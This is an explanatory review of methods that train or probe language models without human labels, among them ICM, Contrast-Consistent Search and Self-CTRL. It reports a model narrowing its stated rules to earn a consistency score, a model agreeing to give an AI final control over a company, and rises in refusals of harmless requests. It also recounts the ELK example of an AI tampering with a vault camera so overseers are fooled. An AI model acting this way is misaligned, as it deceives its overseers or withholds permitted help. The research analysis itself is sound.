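The method approximates mutual predictability by using the probability of each label given only the labels outside its fold, rather than all the other labels. With 5,000 examples, computing it exactly by fine-tuning would take 5,000 copies of the model, each trained on 4,999 labels. With ten folds, it takes only ten copies, each trained on 4,500 labels. Leaving out a tenth of the labels should make little difference when there are thousands. (Wen and colleagues write that the number of runs is the number of examples divided by the number of folds, which would be 500 here, but their pseudocode trains one copy per fold.)

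The fold version also needs much less compute than the original search. Even if every label succeeded on the first attempt, the search would run the model about 12.5 million times to label 5,000 examples. One round with ten folds trains on about 50,000 examples, counting repeats, and relabels 5,000. Training on an example takes more compute than labelling it, and training may require several passes through the data, but the total is still far smaller. The copies can train in parallel.

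The fold version saves work, but it never scores the whole set and has no step that rejects bad changes, so a round could make the labels less predictable. In this respect it is closer to bootstrapped few-shot prompting than to the original search. Fine-tuning a model on labels also differs from including them in its prompt. In the reversal curse, for example, a model may be unable to reverse a fact it learned in fine-tuning, even though it can easily reverse one in its prompt.

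Another weakness of the pseudocode is that step 4 trains the model on every label, and the next round's copies start from that model. So from the second round on, each copy has already trained on the labels in the fold it is about to relabel. If Wen and colleagues ran the method as written, some labels may have survived because the model had memorized them. Starting each round from the original pretrained model would avoid this.

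### The Claude experiments

In the January 2026 revision of their paper, Wen and colleagues applied the fold version to 5,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's data for training assistants. Each pair consists of two replies to the same conversation. The pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet (2025) labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained one reward model on its labels and another on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its released products.

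Each reward model then trained an assistant through 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. In each episode, the assistant wrote a reply and the reward model scored it. A reward model based on the larger Claude 4 Opus then scored both assistants. On average, the assistant trained without human labels matched the other. It did better on chat and safety, and worse on maths and code.

This is a harder test than Alpaca, where the alternative to ICM was one hurried judgement per example. However, 5,000 pairs is a small dataset by commercial standards, and an earlier experiment by the same team used nearly 400,000 examples of Anthropic's data. The result shows that self-generated labels can replace a few thousand good human labels, but not that they can replace all the human judgements behind a released assistant.

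Wen and colleagues also tested the reward models directly on RewardBench, a public benchmark in which a reward model must pick the better of two replies. They varied the model and the number of training pairs.

| Model | ICM, 512 pairs | ICM, 5,000 pairs | ICM on 5,000 pairs compared with 512 human labels | ICM on 5,000 pairs compared with 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 63% | 69% | 15.2% better | slightly better |
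| Claude 4 Sonnet | 74% | 79% | 6% better | worse on average |

The comparison with 512 human labels is relevant to a company that can afford only a few hundred, but ICM had ten times as many examples. For Claude 4 Sonnet, ICM's 6% lead implies that the model trained on 512 human labels scored between 73% and 75%, depending on whether the 6% means percentage points. ICM scored 74% with 512 pairs, so the two kinds of label were about equally useful at that size, and ICM's lead came from the extra data. For the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM was ahead even with equal numbers of pairs.

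Wen and colleagues expect ICM's advantage to grow because unlabelled data is practically unlimited. Their results partly support this, since going from 512 to 5,000 pairs added five or six points. But for Claude 4 Sonnet, human labels performed about as well as ICM's at 512 pairs and better at 5,000, so they must have gained even more from the extra data. The simple unsupervised methods that Shrivastava and colleagues tested usually gained nothing from more data, although their training sets were larger to begin with.

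Much of the benefit of human labels seems to come from two difficult parts of RewardBench, Chat-hard and Math-debiased. Most of the reward models scored close to chance on these, but the Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels scored 66%. Wen and colleagues say it is unsurprising that good outside labels help on tasks like mathematical reasoning, where a model's existing abilities limit what ICM can draw out. They still expect ICM to beat human labels once models are far better than people at the task. That may happen, but Claude 4 Sonnet gained more from human labels than the weaker Haiku did, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily benefit less from them.

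### A worse reward model and an equally good assistant

A less accurate reward model may have produced an equally good assistant because accuracy is an incomplete guide to how useful a reward model is. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), which trains models to score the individual steps of a solution without human labels, reaches this conclusion and cites a finding that the most accurate reward models are not always the best for training. During training, a reward model only has to compare replies that the assistant writes. If it fails mainly on unusual pairs of replies, the assistant may rarely be affected.

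The other explanation is that the human-labelled assistant was better and the judge failed to detect this. The judge was Anthropic's reward model, which could have been biased in either direction. If it was trained on human preferences like those in the human-labelled training set, it may have favoured the assistant trained on them, which would make the tie more impressive. But the judge belongs to the same family of models that produced ICM's labels, and may have made some of the same mistakes. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that a model from another family would catch more of these mistakes.

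A reward model trained on human preferences can also overrate replies that look right, as the time-limited human judges did. Two assistants can then get the same score even if one is wrong more often.

The results by subject make this more worrying. The assistant trained on ICM's labels did worse than the one trained on human labels on maths and code, where mistakes are easiest to demonstrate, and better on chat, where quality is partly a matter of taste. ICM's labels may have been worse in every subject, with the judge detecting this only in maths and code, or they may have been worse only in those two, as would follow from Wen and colleagues' explanation. Researchers could run the programs and check the mathematical answers without any reward model. For chat and safety, they would need human raters with enough time to check the replies, or at least judges from several companies. The average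 also depends on the mix of tasks, and a test with more programming would have put the assistant trained on human labels ahead.

The weakness on maths and code matters less for training, because developers can often reward correct answers and working programs directly, without self-generated labels.

Reinforcement learning adds a risk because it pushes the assistant towards replies the reward model overrates. One commenter under Wen and colleagues' announcement worried that a reward model trained on its own labels would be overconfident, and suggested giving less reward when the model is unsure. The researcher who mentored the follow-up project replied that multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change which reply scores highest. He thought the real danger was a reward model that ranks bad replies above good ones, and predicted that correcting its confidence wouldn't have stopped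 OpenAI from building sycophantic models.

His argument seems right for ICM, because its most harmful mistakes would be confident and systematic. For example, if the labels consistently favoured longer replies, the assistant could learn over 250,000 episodes to write needlessly long replies. Correcting the reward model's confidence would also require some examples with known answers, which ICM is meant to do without.

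The June 2025 version of the paper reported a clearer win with smaller models. ICM labelled 6,000 examples, and a first reward model trained on these labelled the rest of the nearly 400,000 examples. The final reward model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, against 72.2% for one trained on human labels. After 20,000 episodes, the resulting assistant, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, won 60% of comparisons against the human-supervised assistant, again judged by an Anthropic reward model. The released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much more training, won 92% against the same human-supervised assistant.

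### Moral judgements

Alizadeh and colleagues trained an assistant on moral judgements in a similar way. Their earlier tests on the Norm Bank and ETHICS benchmarks gave them some reason to expect this to work. On the Norm Bank, without examples in the prompt, the chat versions of the two Llama models were about 8 points more accurate than the pretrained versions. Adding many human-labelled examples barely helped the chat models, and ICM's labels were more accurate than the answers of either version.

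On ETHICS, the Llama models improved least on utilitarian questions, as Mistral had. The 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy rose from just under 80% to 94% on questions about duty and fairness, but only from 76% to 82% on utilitarian questions. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from about 58% to 80% on duty and fairness, and from 52% to 60% on utilitarian questions.

Their test of social bias is harder to interpret. All the models failed much less often when a statement about human rights used "should have" instead of "have". Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that models have learned people's hopes for equality. But some of the failures with "have" may describe the world accurately. For example, a model that denies that North Koreans have the right to leave their country isn't necessarily biased against them.

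To train the assistant, the researchers used about 199,000 examples from the Norm Bank. ICM labelled 4,000 of them, and a first reward model based on Mistral labelled the rest. They then trained the final reward model on the whole set. Its accuracy was between 71.3% and 75.4%, which they describe as close to that of a reward model trained on human labels. After 10,000 episodes of reinforcement learning with the final reward model, the assistant won 71.7% of comparisons against one trained with the human-labelled reward model.

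Alizadeh and colleagues don't name the judge of these comparisons, so the 71.7% is hard to interpret. If the judge was the reward model used to train the winning assistant, for instance, the result would be almost guaranteed. The version of the study in the conference proceedings leaves the experiment out. We also learn little from the experiment about ICM's search, which supplied only about 2% of the labels.

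### What people still have to supply

People still decide what the labels should mean, even when nobody labels any examples. In the Haiku experiment, the instruction was to choose the reply that was more "helpful, harmless, and honest". Wen and colleagues write that ICM still needs a task description or a constitution (a set of written principles for an assistant), because ICM gives only limited control over how the resulting model behaves. When they asked a model only which of two poems was better, ICM could not detect their preference for poems that mention the sun.

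Wen and colleagues propose combining ICM with constitutional AI, in which a model judges replies by written principles. People would write the principles, and ICM would label which of two replies follows them more closely. A reward model would learn from those labels, and reinforcement learning would then train the assistant. They don't test this proposal, but every stage after people write the principles is the same as in the Claude experiment.

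The proposal would save labelling, but people would still have to check how the model interprets the principles. For example, a model could read the principle that an assistant should protect privacy as a ban on revealing a user's details to others, or as a ban on discussing any named person. ICM would tend to favour whichever reading the model applies more confidently. Most pairs of replies would get the same label under both readings, so people would need to look for pairs on which the readings disagree.

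Wen and colleagues suggest using scalable oversight for these checks, which means giving people tools, such as models that write critiques, to help them judge work they couldn't assess alone. Alizadeh and colleagues likewise call human oversight "essential" for moral judgements. According to a comment under the announcement, one person replicating ICM had a model label everyday moral dilemmas and explain its labels. According to its explanation, the labels separated restraint and self-care from assertiveness and duty, so they would not have suited someone who wanted to separate right from wrong. Such explanations may be unreliable, but this one would at least have prompted a closer look.

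Examples can make a principle less ambiguous, and Mahbub and colleagues tested what makes a good set of examples. They changed some of ICM's labels for each group so that the set was just as accurate but less coherent. On both opinion surveys, the assistant's accuracy on new questions was about eight points lower with the altered examples than with the originals. On the survey of national opinion, the altered examples were no better than having none. So a company that illustrates a principle with examples should check both that each one is right and that they fit together.

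A few human answers can also help when the model does poorly on a group. Mahbub and colleagues took the three countries on which ICM had done worst and set the labels on the questions where it was least certain, using human answers from existing survey data. They used four answers per country, one in each of four separate searches.

| Country | Answers to the least certain questions | Answers chosen by active learning | Answers to random questions |
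|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 70% | 37% | 42% |
| Britain | 76% | 72% | 61% |
| Indonesia | 61% | 54% | 54% |

The table shows accuracy on new questions. Active learning refers to standard methods for choosing which examples people should label. For Nigeria, choosing the least certain questions raised accuracy by 33 points. A single answer contains little information about Nigerian opinion, so it probably helped by steering each search towards a different set of labels.

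Because Mahbub and colleagues selected the three worst results, some improvement was likely by chance alone. That doesn't explain the lead over random questions. But all the searches used the same random seed, so other seeds might give a smaller lead. For the other countries, the human answers made no significant difference.

Mahbub and colleagues also warn that a model learns about a group from patterns in text, which are only a proxy for what the group's members value. The model may be least accurate about places with little presence on the internet. Even if an assistant has a written principle to respect local values, somebody still has to ask the people who live there what those values are.

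## What other kinds of agreement between answers have been used for training?

ICM looks for agreement among the labels on a whole collection of questions. Most other methods compare answers that are more closely related, such as a model's verdicts on a statement and on its negation. Agreement is easier to define for closely related answers, but there can also be more ways for them to agree and still be wrong.

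### A statement and its negation

Exactly one of the two answers to a clear yes-or-no question is true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used this fact to look for what a model treats as true without relying on what it writes. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

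For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the researchers write one version with the answer "Yes" and another with "No", and record the model's activations for each. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from those of each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", because otherwise the most obvious difference between the two would be the last word. Then they train a probe, a simple formula that turns the activations into a probability that the answer is correct.

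If p_yes is the probe's probability for the "Yes" version and p_no its probability for the "No" version, training makes this loss as small as possible, on average over all the questions:

L = [p_yes − (1 − p_no)]² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when the smaller probability is zero, so it pushes the probe toward confident answers.

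| p_yes | p_no | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the second term, a probe that answered 0.5 to everything would be perfect. Without the first, a probe could call every version false.

The last two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers, so the loss can't determine which side of the probe means "Yes". Burns and colleagues describe a way to work this out without labels, using statements that join two claims with "and", but in their tests they took whichever reading was more accurate. That choice uses the correct answers and prevents any score from falling below 50%. It gives an accurate probe little help, since a few labelled examples would provide the same information, but it inflates the score of a probe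 that is close to guessing.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment that made each model choose the two options equally often. These averages exclude a sixth model because it had been trained on nearly all the datasets. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained much information that CCS didn't find.

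CCS had its largest advantage over the model's own answers when the prompt was misleading. When the prompt included a series of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence for this advantage comes from one model.

CCS trains only the probe, so improving the model itself would require fine-tuning it on the probe's answers.

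Wen and colleagues compared CCS with ICM on their three main tasks:

| Task | CCS | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 63% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | 53% | 68.0% |

On Alpaca, CCS did little better than guessing. The gap between ICM and CCS on TruthfulQA is harder to interpret, because ICM's rules there grouped the answers by their golden labels. ICM's lead also doesn't show that mutual predictability is the better signal, because ICM fine-tunes the whole model while CCS fits one simple formula to it. Bootstrapped few-shot prompting also did about as well as ICM on these tasks without computing mutual predictability.

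CCS does link different questions in one way, by using a single probe for all of them. But its loss has no term for truth, and Farquhar and others later showed that features unrelated to truth can achieve an equally low loss.

### A claim and what follows from it

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek et al., 2024) uses consistency across a set of related claims, rather than only between a claim and its negation. The model writes claims that follow from or contradict a seed claim, then estimates how likely each one is to be true. The method picks the most probable contradiction-free set of true-or-false verdicts and fine-tunes the model on the claims judged true.

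Suppose a model gives a 60% chance to "Sydney is the capital of Australia", 20% to "The capital of Australia is in New South Wales" and 55% to "Canberra is the capital of Australia" (these numbers are invented). If the first claim is true, the second must be true and the third false. The product of the probabilities for those verdicts is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.45, or about 0.05. Accepting only the Canberra claim gives 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.55, or about 0.18. The second product is higher, so the model trains on Canberra, even though it favoured Sydney when asked directly.

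The correction works only because the model's other beliefs were more accurate than its first answer. If it had given New South Wales 70% and Canberra 30%, the same calculation would have favoured Sydney by about 0.29 to 0.04, and training would have reinforced the mistake.

The model proposes the connections between claims itself, so people don't have to write the rules in advance, as they do for ICM. But it may propose a false connection, which could make the method reject a true claim. The seed can also come from a trusted document, in which case the method spreads a new fact to its consequences and is no longer fully unsupervised.

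### Different wordings of one question

If a model changes its answer when the wording changes, at least one of the answers is wrong. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, turn this into a training method for tasks with a fixed list of labels. (A related approach trains a model to answer alike with and without a misleading hint in the prompt.)

The model answers 4 to 15 wordings of each question. If more than half of the answers agree, the majority answer becomes the label, and training raises its probability under every wording. Otherwise, the method skips the question. A second part of the loss averages the model's probabilities across the wordings that gave the majority answer most confidently, and moves its probabilities under the remaining wordings towards that average.

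Agreement here is the chance that two different wordings, picked at random, get the same label. If seven of ten wordings get "yes" and three get "no", this chance is 53%. With a nine-to-one split, it is 80%.

Over eleven datasets, the method raised the average agreement of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small assistant, from 66.9% to 78.5%. Its average F1, a score out of 100 that takes account of both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 47.5 to 56.5. A small Llama model improved by similar amounts. The averages hide a large difference between datasets:

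| Dataset | Agreement before and after | F1 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 50.9% → 77.0% | 35.4 → 70.3 |
| StoryCloze (how a story ends) | 85.2% → 97.3% | 85.4 → 96.3 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 74.3% → 75.2% | 42.4 → 41.7 |
| WiC (whether a word has the same sense twice) | 85.0% → 87.0% | 11.5 → 10.0 |

On the last two datasets, the majority answer was often wrong, so training towards it made the model slightly more consistent but slightly worse. The WiC row shows most clearly that consistent answers can still be wrong. Before any training, the model's answers agreed with each other 85% of the time, but its F1 was very low, probably because it gave nearly every example the same label.

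Most of the improvement comes from the majority label. Training on that label alone raised agreement as much as the full method did, and it raised F1 by 8.4 points, compared with 8.9 for the full method. An earlier technique, which pulls the answers to all the wordings towards their average without choosing one of them, raised F1 by only 1.4 points and slightly lowered agreement.

The gains carried over to wordings not used in training and to other datasets, with F1 rising in 74 of 80 combinations of training and test dataset. However, Hejabi and colleagues took two steps that wouldn't be possible without labelled data. They didn't train on the three datasets with the least reliable majority labels in this test, and they could identify those datasets only by checking them against the correct answers. They also chose which version of each trained model to keep by its F1 on labelled examples.

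### A stated rule and actual behaviour

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model's descriptions of its own behavior agree with how it behaves. For example, when asked how it handles requests that encourage discrimination, Llama 3.1 8B answered that it wouldn't respond to them, but it then complied when a user asked it to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers.

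Their method relies on a consistency function, written φ, which takes a stated rule and a response and returns a high score if the rule predicts the response. The model writes each without seeing the other. Training can then close a gap from either side. Explanation training keeps the behaviour and changes the rule, by having the model write several candidate rules and rewarding those that best fit its usual response. Behaviour training keeps the rule and rewards the responses that fit it best. A weight λ mixes the two:

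L = λ · L_behaviour + (1 − λ) · L_explanation

In the first experiment, where φ is exact, Pres and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on simulated flips of 100 named coins, each with its own chance of heads. For half the coins, the model also learned the chance as a number. For the rest, it saw only flips, and it could imitate these coins but couldn't state their chance of heads.

Explanation training then used 40 of the coins known only from flips. The model generates flips of a coin and separately states the coin's chance of heads, and φ is the average log probability of the model's flips under the stated chance. If 70 of 100 flips are heads, φ is −0.61 for a stated chance of 0.7, −0.69 for 0.5 and −0.76 for 0.9, so the reward is highest when the stated chance matches the flips.

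The researchers measured the match with R², which is 1 if the stated chances are perfect and 0 if they're no better than giving every coin the average. R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65 on the 40 coins. On ten more coins that the consistency training never used, it rose from 0.24 to 0.64, about the same as for a model that had learned the true chances of the other 90. Ten coins are too few for a precise comparison, but the model had clearly learned something general about reporting its own flips. Its stated chances also moved closer to the coins' true chances, which could happen only because its flips were already roughly right.

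The second experiment concerns refusals, where no formula can determine whether a response follows a rule. Instead, eight copies of the original model judge whether the response complies, and φ is their average score. The copies are told to favour different moral views, such as utilitarianism or a rejection of it. Pres and colleagues expected them to disagree more about a vague rule than about a precise one.

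To test the results, they gave the model's stated rules to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote new requests that the model should refuse or accept under those rules. They also measured how often the model failed on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and how often it refused harmless ones.

| Training | Refused when its rule said it should | Failed on HarmBench | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
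| None | 36% | 15.0% | 1–3% |
| Rules only | 92% | under 15% | 3% |
| Rules and behaviour | 91% | 3.5% | 7% |
| Behaviour only | 62% | 0.5% | 10% |

Pres and colleagues describe the increase in harmless refusals as small. A rise to one in ten would still annoy users.

The 92% should be interpreted carefully, because a rule can become more accurate by forbidding less. One user asked the model to read applicants' statements and flag minority candidates who might struggle with a university's "traditional values". The original model agreed to help, despite its rule against promoting discrimination. After explanation training it still agreed, but its rule now banned only things like recipes for illegal explosives. All eight jurors judged the response compliant, and the score rose from 0 to 1. After behaviour training, the model refused the request.

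In another case, the model agreed to write a policy giving an AI assistant final control over a company's priorities. Its new rule on human control over AI forbade instructions for hacking credit cards. Such a rule is honest, and an auditor could see how little it forbids. But the signal rewards honesty about bad behaviour as much as it rewards good behaviour. The narrower rules may also have made the refusal test easier, because Gemini based the test requests on them and models usually refuse to help with serious crimes.

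Without extra measures, the training often led to meaningless agreement, with models drifting towards the same principle for every kind of request, such as "be safe", which fits almost any response. The researchers had to require specific criteria, add a reward that discouraged needless refusals and mix in ordinary training examples. Even then, the method improved Qwen3-8B's rules much less. That model complied with nearly every request, so its behaviour gave no evidence about where a rule should set the boundary between complying and refusing, and vague and precise rules scored about the same.

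It is also unclear how much the stated rule improves behaviour. When Pres and colleagues rewarded responses that the model said it would endorse, without showing it any rule, the results were slightly better than those of behaviour training on Gemini's requests.

### Repeated answers to one question

Agreement between several answers to the same question is a popular reward for reinforcement learning because it can be measured without a second question. In the simplest version, the model answers a question several times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 if it doesn't. Another version rewards low entropy, so a response scores higher when the model's probability for each next word is concentrated on fewer options.

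*CoRE* (2026) reports that majority-vote rewards raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points across seven models and five benchmarks. A refinement that also considers the model's confidence and the similarity of its reasoning raised accuracy by 21.7 points.

But the gains may not last. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B for longer and found that accuracy under majority-vote rewards fell sharply late in the run, while the entropy reward led to excessively long responses. Yang and colleagues blame a feedback loop in which the model produces both the answers and the standard for judging them, so a mistake that wins the vote becomes more common and more likely to win the next one.

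One remedy is to use another model's majority vote. Two models answer the same questions, and each is rewarded for matching the other's most common answer. The models share no parameters, and neither is given the other's reasoning.

A simplified theory shows when this should help. It assumes a question with one right and one wrong answer. A model that learns from its own votes ends up right if its initial chance of answering correctly is above one half, and wrong if it is below. Two models that learn from each other's votes both end up right if their initial chances add up to more than 1, and both end up wrong if the sum is less than 1. With chances of 0.9 and 0.2, the stronger model corrects the weaker one. With 0.6 and 0.3, both end up wrong, although the stronger model would have ended up right by learning from its own votes.

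The exchange should therefore help most when the models are good at different questions. Before training, exactly one model was right on 29–31% of problems when the two came from different families, compared with 19–25% for two copies of the same model. Yang and colleagues got the best results by combining different families with different wordings of the questions. This combination averaged 49.8% accuracy over four models and seven benchmarks, compared with 47.9% for each model's own majority vote. Across the twelve runs with paired models, pairs that agreed less at the end of training had gained more.

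The improvement of two points is modest for a method that trains two models at once, although the method also beat majority voting with the same total budget. Its larger benefit is stability, which matters because a developer without correct answers would find it hard to know when to stop training. By the end of the long runs, the paired models were about 22 points ahead of majority voting on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. In the main results, their lead on that benchmark was never more than 5 points, probably because those scores come from earlier in training.

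### What each kind of agreement can detect

Each signal detects a mistake only if something it compares with the answer doesn't contain the same mistake.

| What has to agree | A mistake it can expose | A mistake it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A statement and its negation | Accepting both or rejecting both | Accepting a falsehood and rejecting its negation |
| A claim and its consequences | A false belief that clashes with others | A set of false beliefs that fit together |
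| Wordings of one question | An error that a few wordings trigger | An error under most wordings |
| A stated rule and behaviour | Breaking the rule | Bad behaviour that the rule permits |
| Samples of one question | An occasional slip | A wrong answer the model usually gives |
| Two models' answers | An error that only one of them usually makes | An error they share |
| Labels on many questions | Scattered errors | Errors that follow a rule |

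The row on samples is too pessimistic when a model trains on many questions together. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that each training step uses a whole batch of questions to update one set of parameters. In their measurements, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong majority vote on one question therefore does little damage by itself, because the other questions outweigh it. The theory behind Co-RL omits this effect because it describes training on one question at a time.

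Whether wrong votes do harm depends on whether they push the model in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct labels in two ways and comparing each resulting training step with the step from clean labels. Their measure is 1 if the two steps point the same way, 0 if they're unrelated and negative if they point in opposing directions.

| Share of wrong labels | Errors at random | Errors that follow a rule about length |
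|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The length rule marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. With nearly a third of the labels wrong at random, the model still learned in the right direction, but the same share of errors that followed a single rule pushed it slightly the wrong way. Labels from real majority votes on maths problems behaved like those with random errors, with values between 0.997 and 1.013 on five models (values above 1 come from estimation error).

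This explains how a model can learn answers that would have lost a majority vote among its own answers. Qwen3-4B's majority answer was wrong on 66 hard problems. After 20 steps of training on other problems, its majority answer was correct on 13 of them. ICM's original search gets a similar effect from the labels in its prompt.

Correct labels still did better, raising the accuracy of the model's majority answer on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for majority-vote rewards. Wilson and colleagues can't fully explain this gap, though they found that errors from different steps were slightly aligned, so they built up a little faster than random errors would. They expect true labels to help most where the same mistake recurs across many questions, as with a widely shared misconception. Their training runs were short and used a single Qwen model, from a family that improves on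 some benchmarks even with random rewards.

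## When does consistency pick out the wrong concept?

Wen and colleagues designed one task so that ICM would fail at it. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, and the researchers kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun. That poem counted as the better one. The pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama was told only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than random guessing.

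Llama can recognise the word "sun", but nothing in its training connects the word with a poem's quality, so the task description did not convey the concept the researchers wanted. ICM may well have found labels that predicted each other but followed a more ordinary criterion for judging poems. The score would not have shown that this was the wrong criterion, but anyone who wanted sun poems would notice after reading a few labels and could add the sun to the task description.

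ICM's score favours whichever concept the model applies most confidently, so it can pick out the wrong concept even when the model has the right one. This case is more dangerous because the errors are harder to notice. Suppose the labels on a set of medical claims follow what most people believe. Most of the labels would be right, and someone who checked a few familiar claims would find no mistakes. The errors would all be popular misconceptions, which the person checking probably shares.

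### What people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described a version of this problem before CCS or ICM existed. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions, and the system takes the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. Some actions would tamper with the camera or swap the diamond for a fake, and the video would still look fine. The predictor has to take the tampering into account to predict that video correctly, so it has information that people watching the video lack.

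An obvious remedy is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal calculations. People can supply the correct answers only for simple cases, where they can tell what happened. Christiano and colleagues point out that two kinds of reporter would answer correctly in all of these cases: a direct translator, which bases its answers on what the predictor has calculated, and a human simulator, which gives the answers a person would give after watching the video.

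The two reporters give identical answers in training, so the training data provide no reason to prefer either. They disagree only when the tampering is too clever for people to spot, and then the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces them.

ICM avoids this last difficulty because it doesn't train on human answers. But it could still produce labels that match what people believe rather than what is true. A sensible person's beliefs mostly obey the rules of logic, and a model trained on a vast amount of human writing should be good at predicting them. These labels could therefore satisfy the consistency rules and also predict each other well.

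A pretrained model can learn more than how to imitate human writers, because its training text also includes things like experimental data and the output of programs, which it can't predict well from people's opinions alone. The blog task is also evidence of this. Llama was much better than people at guessing which post a man wrote, so it can't have been reporting what people would guess.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

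Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that CCS probes can find something other than truth. They first proved that any way of dividing questions into two groups can achieve a perfect CCS loss.

For example, take a set of film reviews, each with one version that calls it positive and one that calls it negative. Add the word "Banana" to the end of both versions for half the reviews, and "Shed" for the rest. Now imagine a probe that gives these probabilities:

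| Review ends in | "Positive" version | "Negative" version | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shed | 1 | 0 | Positive |
| Banana | 0 | 1 | Negative |

The two probabilities for each review add up to 1, and each is either 0 or 1, so the loss is zero even though the probe's verdict depends only on the added word. A second proof, which uses a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows that for any probe and any choice of verdicts, there is another probe that gives those verdicts and has the same loss as the first.

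These proofs don't show that training would find such a probe, or that a formula as simple as CCS's could express it. The researchers therefore ran the banana test on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, training each kind of probe from 50 random starting points. With ordinary prompts, the probes classified reviews as positive or negative with high accuracy. With the added words, accuracy fell to 50%, and many CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

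Two standard statistical methods made the same mistake as Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the model's activations vary most, and k-means groups the activations into clusters. Neither uses a consistency rule, yet PCA's classifications agreed with those of CCS more often than their accuracies alone would explain. The consistency rule may therefore contribute little, and CCS may mostly find whichever feature is most prominent.

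In the next test, a character called Alice gave a randomly chosen positive or negative opinion of each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This resembles the human simulator, but the prompt also described Alice as an expert and said that everyone agrees with her and copies her answers, so repeating her answer is a natural way to continue the text. With an assistant-style version of Google's T5 model, the effect was as clear only when Alice repeated her view emphatically. Farquhar and colleagues also concede that the probes might detect only whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appears twice, rather than tracking her opinion.

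A subtler test rules out this last explanation, because Alice no longer states an opinion on the text being classified. The task was to choose the topic of a text. In the prompt's examples, Alice answered correctly except when the text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer on new texts about companies, as Alice would have, while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means remained accurate, so this effect was less general than the others.

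Even prompt wording that a researcher might choose innocently affected accuracy. On TruthfulQA, Chinchilla's probes were more accurate when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected the model's knowledge shouldn't need this instruction. Adding it is an easy improvement for someone who only wants correct labels, but choosing the best prompt requires some questions with known answers.

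Burns and colleagues had argued that truth is a salient feature, because CCS often worked well with very few unlabelled examples. Both teams could be right, since truth may stand out on ordinary benchmark questions while something else stands out when the data contain a stronger pattern. They disagree about how many features in a model could be mistaken for truth. Burns suggested that few features behave like truth, so people could examine each one and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect a great many, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet.

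Wen and colleagues write that mutual predictability addresses this criticism of CCS. Their sun-poem test doesn't support the claim, and the banana example suggests a reason to doubt it. After a few examples, labels that follow the added word would be almost perfectly predictable, probably more so than labels that follow the reviews' sentiment, so they would score higher. ICM might still avoid them if its early labels happened to follow sentiment.

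### Truth against a stronger signal

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on more realistic data, using bootstrapped few-shot prompting in place of ICM. They didn't test fine-tuning on the labels, so their results provide little evidence about whether it would reduce or reinforce the errors.

The methods fall into two families. In the first, a pretrained Llama model labels claims directly, given no examples, randomly labelled examples or bootstrapped ones. In the second, a probe reads the model's activations. Some probes use CCS or PCA. Others are easy-to-hard probes, which learn from correct labels on an easy task (judging statements about which of two numbers is larger) in the hope that they will also recognise truth on hard questions. In every case the model judges each claim without reasoning step by step.

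As in the original CCS tests, the researchers used the correct answers to decide which side of each unsupervised probe meant "true", which gives those probes an advantage.

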